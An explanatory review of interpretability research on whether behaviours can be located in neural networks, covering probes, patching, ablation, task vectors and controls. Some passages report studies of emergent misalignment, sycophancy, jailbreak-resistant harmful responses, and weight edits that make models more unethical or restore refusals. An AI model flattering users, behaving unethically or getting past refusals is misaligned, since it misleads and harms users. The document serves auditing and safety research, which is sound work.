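# Can learned behaviours be located inside neural networks? The evidence from weights, activations and theories of specialisation

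## Weights, activations and the claim that behaviours can be located

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. A language model may flatter its users or refuse certain requests because of how training set its numbers, but the engineers who trained it usually cannot identify which numbers are responsible. Much research on the insides of these models nevertheless assumes that a learned behaviour has a location in the network, where researchers can find, read and change it.

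Two practical tasks rely on the assumption that behaviours can be located. The first is auditing, which aims to predict what a model will do. Testing outputs alone is a slow way to do this. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that creators and users routinely discover problematic behaviours years after a large model is trained. The second is removing a known fault without changing the rest of the model, which is feasible only if the fault and the rest do not share all their mechanisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) included monitoring, editing and prediction among the goals of the field, which studies the computations inside networks, and judged that it was still far from achieving most of its goals.

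Three bodies of work support the assumption that learned behaviours can be located inside a network. Some researchers study the network's weights, the numbers set by training. They compare the weights before and after further training, or delete some of them and see which behaviours disappear. Others study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They look for directions in the activations, then shift the activations along those directions to change the model's behaviour. A third, more theoretical group tries to explain why training should produce specialised parts at all.

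### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

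new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Each layer therefore adds to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads. Each head reads information from the residual stream at one token and writes it to the stream at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. The MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward part) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The outputs of the non-linear function are the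 activations of the layer's neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries per token.

A direction is a particular weighting of the entries in a vector. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products gives the readout, which measures how far the activations point along that direction.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller data set. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion new numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing the original weight matrix W and training only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx. Practitioners call the trained pair a low-rank adapter. Because B and A are thin, the change has a low rank,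 meaning that it contains few independent directions. At rank one, A is a single row and B a single column, so the layer calculates how far the input x points along A and adds that multiple of B to its usual output. For a square matrix 12,288 entries wide, the width of GPT-3, this means training 24,576 numbers and freezing about 151 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even at that width.

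An adapter makes a lasting change to a model's weights, while steering adds a vector to the activations as the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) starts from this difference when comparing the two as ways of adapting a model.

### Behaviours, facts and capabilities

A behaviour is a regularity in what a model does across many inputs. A flattering model, for example, praises both weak essays and doomed business plans. A fact is a single piece of information, such as Meng and colleagues' running example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. A capability is something the model can do whether or not it is inclined to, such as writing a working program in C.

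Psychologists and AI researchers who measure what this literature calls behaviours often call them propensities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Their 28 propensities include risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering like an expert without the necessary information. Propensities can affect performance, as when a reckless agent fails at a task it is capable of doing. In the experiments of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities performed predictably differently because their propensities differed.

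These distinctions matter for any claim about location. The sentence about the Space Needle names its subject and has one right ending, so a researcher knows where in the text to look for the model's recall. A researcher studying flattery has no such place to look. Removing a capability can also be mistaken for locating a behaviour. If researchers destroy a model's ability to program, it will write no insecure code, but this does not mean they have found its tendency to write insecure code.

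### Five claims under one word

Researchers who call a behaviour localised may mean any of the following:

- A few components (neurons, attention heads or layers) produce the behaviour.
- A few directions carry it, though each direction may run across every component.
- The behaviour depends on a few weights, and setting those to zero would end it.
- A small or low-rank change to the weights installed it.
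- An investigator can find whatever carries it without knowing beforehand what the behaviour is.

A behaviour can depend on a single direction in a layer's activations and still be spread over every neuron. Suppose a toy layer has four neurons, each with activation 1, and the strength of the behaviour is the readout along v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is 2. Deleting any one neuron leaves a readout of 1.5, so an experimenter who tried the neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered much. Projecting out v, which means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along v, removes 2v, or (1, 1, 1, 1), and the readout drops to 0.

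Projecting out v sets the whole layer to zero here because the activations lie entirely along v. If the activations were instead (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), they would lie only partly along v. The readout along v would still be 2, and a second behaviour with its own direction, w = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), would have a readout of 1. Projecting out v would then take the readout along v to 0 and leave the one along w at 1. Deleting the first neuron would lower v's readout to 1.25 and w's to 0.25, a proportionally larger drop for the second behaviour than for the one being targeted.

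In real networks, the relation between directions and components has to be measured. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Earlier researchers had found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models, but as Haseeb and Tahir point out, this doesn't settle whether the same components produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned one small model three times, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7%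 to 12.5% in the financial model but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one, where replacing random sets of heads gave 33.5%. The test used just nine prompts, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a handful of heads seems to account for much of the behaviour in the financial model and rather less in the medical one.

A behaviour can depend on a few weights even when many neurons carry it. Suppose the toy layer also has a single weight g that multiplies the readout before it reaches the output. Setting g to zero stops the behaviour, although all four neurons still carry it. Something similar may explain a result in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Orgad and colleagues zeroed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. Harmful answers dropped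 sharply, even under jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), and scores on general benchmarks mostly held up. They claim that these weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, because keeping only them and zeroing the rest collapses the model.

A weight's position in a network is also partly arbitrary. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves the network's computation unchanged. Four neurons can be ordered in 24 ways, and the neurons in a real layer in astronomically many. Two networks trained from scratch could therefore behave identically even if the weights that produce a given behaviour are in different positions. Haseeb and Tahir could compare head positions across their three models because all three derive from the same original model.

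The rank of a change is separate from the number of weights it alters. Adding 0.25 to every entry of a four-by-four matrix alters sixteen weights but is a rank-one change, whereas adding 0.25 to only the four diagonal entries alters four weights and is a rank-four change. The size of a change also doesn't measure how much of the network the behaviour uses afterwards. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have a habit, such as writing insecure code, and then asked them about it. With a rank-one adapter in a single layer, 85% of the coding model's answers described the habit correctly, against 82% with rank-32 adapters in every layer. (In a harder setting, a game of luring someone into saying a secret word, the small adapter trailed by 56% to 68% for one of the two words.) But to describe the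 habit, a model has to know English and have some idea of what insecure code is. A rank-one adapter can hardly have supplied that knowledge, which the original model already had and the adapter made use of.

### Finding a behaviour that nobody has described

An investigator who does not know what a behaviour is may be unable to find it even if all four of these claims hold for it (few components, few directions, few weights, a small change). In the toy layer, the investigator sees four activations of 1, which do not distinguish v from w or from any of the infinitely many other directions. The direction v stands out only once the investigator can compare inputs that cause the behaviour with inputs that do not. If a rare phrase triggers the behaviour, the readout may stay at zero on every input the investigator tries. Confining the behaviour to a single neuron would help only a little, because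 every other neuron does something too, and picking out the one that matters requires some idea of what the investigator is worried about.

All the studies above started with that idea. Orgad and colleagues collected harmful responses, then scored each weight by its effect on the probability of those responses. Haseeb and Tahir computed their directions from fifty pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

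A small weight change from fine-tuning comes closest to letting someone locate a behaviour without already knowing what it is. Anyone who has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other to get the exact change. But the result is a set of matrices, and someone still has to work out which inputs make them affect the model and what they make it do. The method offers little for behaviours that arose during the original training, because the only earlier model had not yet learned much.

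Sharkey and colleagues draw a related distinction between two approaches. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, they split the network into parts and then ask what each part does. Unlike the concept-based approach, reverse engineering could reveal a behaviour nobody had named. But it needs a good way to split the network, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units for this.

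### The older dispute about the brain

Brain scientists had a similar argument long before artificial networks existed. In 1824, Pierre Flourens argued that psychological processes have no separate locations in the cortex. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, an 1881 debate between Friedrich Goltz, who agreed with Flourens, and David Ferrier seemed to settle the matter in favour of localised function, though some remained unconvinced.

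The American psychologist Karl Lashley reopened it with experiments on rats. Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that small injuries to the cortex had little or no lasting effect on learned habits, and that the memory loss from larger ones depended on how much tissue was gone and hardly at all on where. The four-neuron layer behaves similarly, since deleting any one neuron causes the same drop of 0.5. Lashley saw that the cells specialised for a habit might be scattered widely and evenly, or that there might be no specialised cells. He favoured the view that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue. In a well-known 1950 essay, he still held that memories are distributed within the functional areas of the cortex, as *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) recounts.

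Lesion studies could not distinguish between the two readings, because both predict the same losses, but later techniques could. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, labelled the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a particular place. They identified 117 of 247 brain regions as likely to hold part of the memory. They then used light to reactivate the labelled cells in twelve regions, and in nine of them this made the mice freeze in a harmless place. Activating randomly labelled cells in the newly identified regions had no such effect. This memory was therefore spread across much of the brain but still belonged to specific cells that an experimenter could find. However, Roy and colleagues knew which memory they were looking for and had labelled its cells as the mice formed it.

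## Tests of where a behaviour resides, and how they can mislead

Roy and colleagues used two kinds of evidence, a correlation and an intervention, to tie a fear memory to particular cells. Researchers who look for behaviours in neural networks use both, with the advantage that they can read every activation exactly and repeat an intervention thousands of times. Even so, a part of a network can pass several of their tests without being where the behaviour comes from.

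### What each test establishes

Decoding is the simplest test. To look for flattery, for example, a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, labels each input by whether the model flattered the user, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the layer contains information about flattery, but later layers may not use it.

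A test of sufficiency adds something to the network and checks whether the behaviour appears. Steering is the usual example. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which deals with a direction that separates one human language from another inside a model, writes it as

h′ = h + αΔd

Here h is the activation vector, d is the direction, Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d, and α sets the strength of the push. If the model switches language, the push was enough to cause the switch, but the model may normally switch by some other means.

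A test of necessity removes something. The same paper projects out the direction d, measuring the activations from their average μ:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

Researchers remove a neuron or an attention head by setting its output to zero or replacing that output with one from an unrelated prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the model needed that part to produce it, but the model may also need the same part for everything else it does.

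A test of specificity therefore checks whether other abilities survive. In one experiment, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) shifts a model's answer from one concept to another, then applies the same shift to a question about a third concept that the model had answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, the paper's main method scored 0.56 for making the intended change and spoiled 21% of the answers about the third concept. Directions from a standard classifier scored 0.35 and spoiled 19%, and directions from simple averages scored 0.16 and spoiled 6%. Simple averages spoiled the fewest answers but were also the least effective at making the intended change, so a figure for side effects means little without the figure for the main effect.

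An intervention may impair one behaviour and spare another simply because the first is easier to break. Mild general damage might ruin a model's long, tailored flattery and leave its one-line refusals intact. A double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs flattery but spares refusal and another does the reverse, rules out this explanation. Researchers have reported this pattern for writing harmful text and refusing to write it. In the four-neuron layer with two behaviours, projecting out v in one test and w in another gives a double dissociation, but deleting neurons one at a time does not, so the result can depend on what the experimenter removes.

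### Activation patching

Much of the evidence about location comes from a more delicate intervention, activation patching, which copies part of one run of the model into another. To find out where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component, such as an MLP layer.
2. Run it again on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome".
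3. Overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones partway through this second run, and let the later layers carry on as usual.
4. Check whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Activation patching copies a component's activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes to the first input's answer, the component carried information that decides between the two answers. Patching disrupts the network less than setting activations to zero, because the component receives values it produces on some input.

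Researchers can also patch a single direction v. They measure the readout along v in both runs, p_A for the Eiffel Tower and p_B for the Colosseum, and change only that much of the second run:

patched activations = activations for B + (p_A − p_B)v

Researchers often use an algorithm to find the direction v rather than choosing it themselves. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, adjusts v until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

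### Decoding and lesions in systems with known workings

A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result with BERT, a language model from 2018. Using activations from a copy of BERT with random weights, a probe trained on 300 sentences from film reviews told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the probe can learn which words go with which label although the network has learned nothing about sentiment. One remedy, amnesic probing, is to delete the information the probe relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

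Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the processor of an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual system might. They plotted the rates of five of these transistors, and none was directly related to that brightness.

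They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped every game. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and in some cases only one. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation. Yet no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, because the transistors form adders and other general-purpose circuits that the games happen to use differently.

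Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A language model also differs from the chip, since training may produce parts that serve one behaviour, whereas engineers deliberately built the chip from general parts. Still, a double dissociation cannot show whether a part serves one behaviour or is general. A part that only flattery seems to need might handle words of praise wherever they occur, and an experimenter who compared flattery only with refusal would not notice.

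### Directions that open a new pathway

Patching largely avoids the weakness of probes when applied to whole components, because it intervenes on the model directly. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a single direction can succeed by creating a route to the output that the model never uses.

The simplest example has three hidden neurons. The network turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x), then adds up 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so its output is x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first carries x but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output strongly but is always 0.

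Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two neurons equally. The activations for the two inputs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the difference between them along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third neuron, which carries the signal. Instead, the variation in the disconnected first neuron led the patch to activate the dormant second neuron, giving it a value that no input could produce.

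A test of necessity does not expose the mistake either. Projecting v out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops to 0, as if the network depended on v. Intervening on the two neurons as a whole does expose it, because patching both completely, or setting both to zero, leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, heads in layers 9 to 11 use it, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Yet distributed alignment search found a direction in that MLP which, when patched, cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP, including that direction, slightly increased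 the preference. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, its effect fell to 13.5%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is not evidence of what the layer has learned.

They got a better result from the residual stream after layer 8, where the learned direction changed the preference by 140.7% (above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name). Removing the part of the direction that the relevant heads cannot read only reduced the effect to 127.5%. They therefore recommended searching in the residual stream and not relying on the final output alone.

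Their argument also applies to fact editing. Meng and colleagues edit a fact with a rank-one change to an MLP's weights, and others later found that these edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, over a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, these edits are nearly equivalent to patches along one direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success does not show that the edited layer stored the fact.

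Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several inventors of distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these results are facts about how networks represent things, not illusions. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores. When they applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the three-neuron network, even the third neuron, which the network actually uses to produce its output, kept only 20% of its effect. By the same calculation, the misleading direction v keeps 40%. Rescaling what remains to unit length restores the full effect for both. So, at least in this network, the test does not distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

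Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from real models was weak. The MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. They further objected that, for factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. This second objection seems fair, but the first is less convincing, because several components usually contribute to the same task in these models, and one that shifts the preference by nearly half would matter if its effect were real. Neither objection undermines the comparison with the whole MLP.

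Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, based a much larger study on that comparison. They proved that if an activation vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the three-neuron network, the sum is exact. Patching along v moves the output by 4, patching along (0.71, −0.71, 0) moves it by −4, and patching the third neuron moves it by 4, for a total of 4.

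In six small models, copying a direction found by alignment search had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one film-review example, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as changing the entire input would, while copying one learned direction moved it 86% as far. At 4,300 sites, the direction had an effect although the whole state had no significant effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% on the same scale.

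The excess comes mainly from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a bigger change in the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a different objective at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Their objective aimed to match that effect, and the typical result was within 3% of it. The usual objective had typically overshot it by between 64% and 200%, depending on the model. All these sites were in the residual stream, so searching there does not prevent the excess. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success has some excess, scoring 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. This does not make the direction spurious, but the size of its effect does not measure how well it isolates the name's position.

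### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The direct effect is how far the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when an experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output from other prompts. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also disrupts whatever depends on the layer.

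Later layers can partly compensate when an earlier layer is ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, which others had suspected as the cause because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach the network to cope with damage. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break components by itself.

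Compensation makes it hard to interpret an ablation that doesn't change the behaviour. It also leaves unclear which layer is responsible, since both the layer that produces the behaviour in the intact model and the layer that takes over after ablation could arguably be called its location. The compensation was incomplete, however, so ablating an important layer still had some effect.

A related effect appears in more recent models even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to add a vector that partly opposed the one added by the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and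 0 means unrelated. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution made the next layer adjust its correction to match.

A direction found in one layer's output may therefore be half gone a layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often takes such a strong push. They found no such correction in GPT-2, which much of the early work on patching used, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to its successors in this respect.

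### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even if a study avoids all these traps and finds a small set of neurons that reproduces the behaviour on its own, another set might do so equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in networks small enough to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

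One study first searched a network that computes XOR for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. It found 85 perfect circuits, then tested which logical operations the neurons in each could be performing. More than one interpretation is possible because XOR can be computed in different ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" is equivalent to "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

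Researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, using patching to check each match. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In a larger set of networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and every network had more than one. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

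Language models are much larger than these networks, and Méloux and colleagues say that the problem could shrink in them. One of their results gives this some support. Networks that had to learn up to four logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations than networks that learned one, and language models learn a great many tasks. But nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so the argument rests only on analogy with the small networks.

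A pragmatist might reply that any explanation will do if it predicts and controls what the model does. Méloux and colleagues think that much of the dispute over dormant pathways comes down to whether researchers share that aim. An engineer who wants to steer a model may not care how the steering works. But deleting one circuit that can produce a behaviour does little to remove it for good if other circuits can produce it too. And an auditor who wants to know what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs can't rely on just any explanation that fits the tested inputs, because explanations that agree on those inputs may differ on others.

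### Controls

Some of these problems have simple remedies. The most common is to repeat the intervention with random directions or weights. A hard push in almost any direction can disrupt a model's behaviour, so *Steering the Language Axis* scales its random directions to give a push of the same size as the real one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the learned ones. For ablation, the control should remove as much activation as the real ablation does, not just the same number of directions. In a residual stream 4,096 entries wide, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so projecting it out will do next to nothing whether or not the target direction is special.

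Randomly chosen heads or weights are still a weak baseline, because most of them matter little for any given prompt. The next-ranked candidates provide a stricter test. If a study claims that ten heads carry a behaviour, it should also ablate the heads ranked eleventh to twentieth. If ablating these has nearly as much effect, the behaviour has no clear boundary at ten. For a learned direction, the natural comparison is with the whole state it belongs to, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's study, because the search tuned the direction for a large effect and random directions were not tuned at all.

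Held-out prompts can reveal overfitting to particular names or phrasings, but not a dormant pathway that works on every prompt. When Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns, the misleading direction passed. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise found that new prompts did not remove the excess in most of their tests.

Rerunning the search on one model with several random seeds shows whether the method settles on the same place each time. Retraining the model with several seeds shows whether the behaviour appears in the same place across training runs, but takes far more compute. Papers often omit even the first check. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports its localisation results from a single seed, following the benchmark it uses, and includes three repeats at only one site, where the scores varied by 0.9 points either way.

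A study should also measure general damage, because a model that can produce only gibberish will also stop flattering its users. Broad benchmarks will detect this kind of collapse, but they are less likely to detect the loss of an ability close to the target behaviour, such as giving deserved praise, so an experimenter has to test for that separately.

Finally, researchers can run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. Such a network has no learned behaviour, so any method that locates one there is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this test and partial versions of it, such as randomising a single block or shuffling the labels. Several of these tests take no more compute than one run of the model, and twenty random draws are enough for a conventional test of significance.

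## Weight changes that add or remove a behaviour

Ablation and patching test the parts of a finished model. Fine-tuning instead gives researchers the exact weight change that installed a behaviour. They can enlarge this change, reverse it or add it to another copy of the model, and see how the behaviour changes.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this change a task vector. With θ₀ for the original weights, written as one long list, and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones,

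τ = θ₁ − θ₀

new weights = θ + λτ

θ can be the original model or any other with the same architecture, and λ sets the strength of the change. If θ is the original model, λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 moves the weights halfway there, and a negative λ moves them in the opposite direction. For example, to make a model less toxic, one could fine-tune a copy on toxic text and subtract its task vector from the original. Ilharco and colleagues also added the vectors for several tasks to one model. The resulting model could do all the tasks, and sometimes did better than models fine-tuned on a single task.

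Fine-tuned copies of one model keep its neurons in the same order, so a researcher can subtract one copy's weights from another's directly. With separately trained networks, the researcher would first have to match up the neurons, using methods that Han and colleagues survey.

Arithmetic on weights can work even though a network is far from linear, because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. The effects of two small weight changes therefore roughly add up. *First-Order Steering* (2026) shows that when the changes are small, any smooth recipe for merging fine-tuned models that respects each model's own update reduces to adding task vectors. This holds whether the changes alter ten weights or all of them. So successful addition suggests that the changes were small, but doesn't show that each task has its own part of the network.

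The small size of the weight changes is not the whole explanation either. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models, which match images to text, with linear approximations and added their task vectors again. Accuracy fell considerably, so the non-linear part of the network must contribute to addition. Subtracting a task, however, worked better in the linear versions.

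Addition also requires that the tasks do not interfere. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the success of addition to task vectors being roughly perpendicular. Perpendicular task vectors can still both change every weight, just as v and w in the four-neuron layer both involve every neuron.

### Contrastive weight arithmetic

A fine-tuned model picks up more than the trait its trainers had in mind. Training on flattering answers may also teach it the length and tone of those answers. In 2025, Fierro and Roger tried to cancel such side effects by training a second copy on the opposite trait. Their method has four steps:

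1. Give the model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) asking for the trait, such as sycophancy, and collect its answers to simple questions.
2. Do the same with a system prompt asking for the opposite trait.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts, so that the copies learn to show the traits without instructions.
4. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first copy's.

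The result, w = θ₊ − θ₋, is the difference between two task vectors. Suppose only two weights change, one affecting flattery and the other the length of answers. If the flattering copy moved by (3, 2) and the opposite copy by (−3, 2), then w is (6, 0), and the change in length cancels. If the flattering answers had been longer than the others, some of the change in length would have remained in w.

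Fierro and Roger added w to the original model and to models fine-tuned from it, and compared this with steering along persona vectors, directions in activations computed from a similar contrast. On questions about sycophancy that differed from the training questions, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Adding w worked better, especially at changing an answer's content as well as its tone. They found much the same in a toy problem, where a model was trained to find greatest common divisors on prompts in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested on prompts in which the user always suggested a wrong one.

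They also tried to make models more unethical. The weight change carried over better than activation steering to multiple-choice questions that the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, activation steering more often led to reasoning that contradicted the final answer, although the results depended heavily on the format of the question.

Fierro and Roger also tried to restore refusals in a model trained to answer school maths problems without ever refusing, using a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. When they tested the model on harmful questions written in the style of maths problems, adding the weight difference restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing refusals into the maths training also generalised surprisingly far, so weight arithmetic may have little advantage over ordinary training in this case.

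The comparison covers only one kind of activation steering, and Fierro and Roger measured side effects with narrow multiple-choice tests. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that their method changes only the target behaviour. It compared a contrastive weight difference for refusal with an edit confined to a small circuit, at strengths where the two edited models refused harmful requests about equally often. The model with the unrestricted difference almost always refused more harmless requests. The test is fair because the rates of refusing harmful requests were matched first, though it was run by the developers of the circuit edit.

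Fierro and Roger also used weight differences to monitor training. They computed the weight difference w for an "evil" trait, then measured its cosine similarity with the task vector of a newly fine-tuned model. With a few odd exceptions, the similarity showed which models had trained on data that causes emergent misalignment. This method doesn't require a prompt that makes the new model misbehave, which is an advantage if the behaviour is rare. It does require a weight difference for the right trait, so someone must have already described the trait and trained models to show it. The output is also a single number, so an auditor can learn little from it about what to do next.

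All these experiments use w as a whole. They show that a direction in weight space can strengthen or weaken a trait, but not which layers or matrices the effect depends on.

### The layers behind a weight difference

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) analysed such a difference. The researchers trained models on competitive-programming problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test. Looser rewards counted only tests with inputs below a length limit, which was as low as 100 characters. A brute-force program can pass the short tests even if it would run out of time on long inputs, so a loose reward encourages correct but slow programs.

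A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of 1,000 characters exceeded the time or memory limit on 17.3% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 8.7% under the strictest reward. Wrong answers and crashes were less common with the character limit, at 37.5% compared with 49.0%. The share of problems solved hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues gave the slow programs a hundred times as long and had a language model judge those that still did not finish. Between 5% and 32% of the slow programs were also wrong, depending on the setting. The trade-off remained after they corrected for this.

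They then subtracted the strict model's weights from the loose model's and moved along the difference in both directions. Points between the two models gave intermediate mixes of slow and wrong programs. Points beyond the strict model gave fewer slow programs than any training run had, but also more wrong ones. On 141 problems solved by both the strict model and the model at twice the distance from loose to strict, the more distant model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's. Much further out, the models began to use up their token allowance without producing a usable answer. A single direction therefore controls the tendency to write slow code, but it also affects correctness.

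The change in weights gave little indication of where this tendency came from. From the third layer on, nearly every layer accounted for close to 1.56% of the total squared change, the share each would have if the change were spread evenly across all 64 layers. The change was also not low-rank, since the ten largest directions within a layer accounted for only 10% to 19% of that layer's change.

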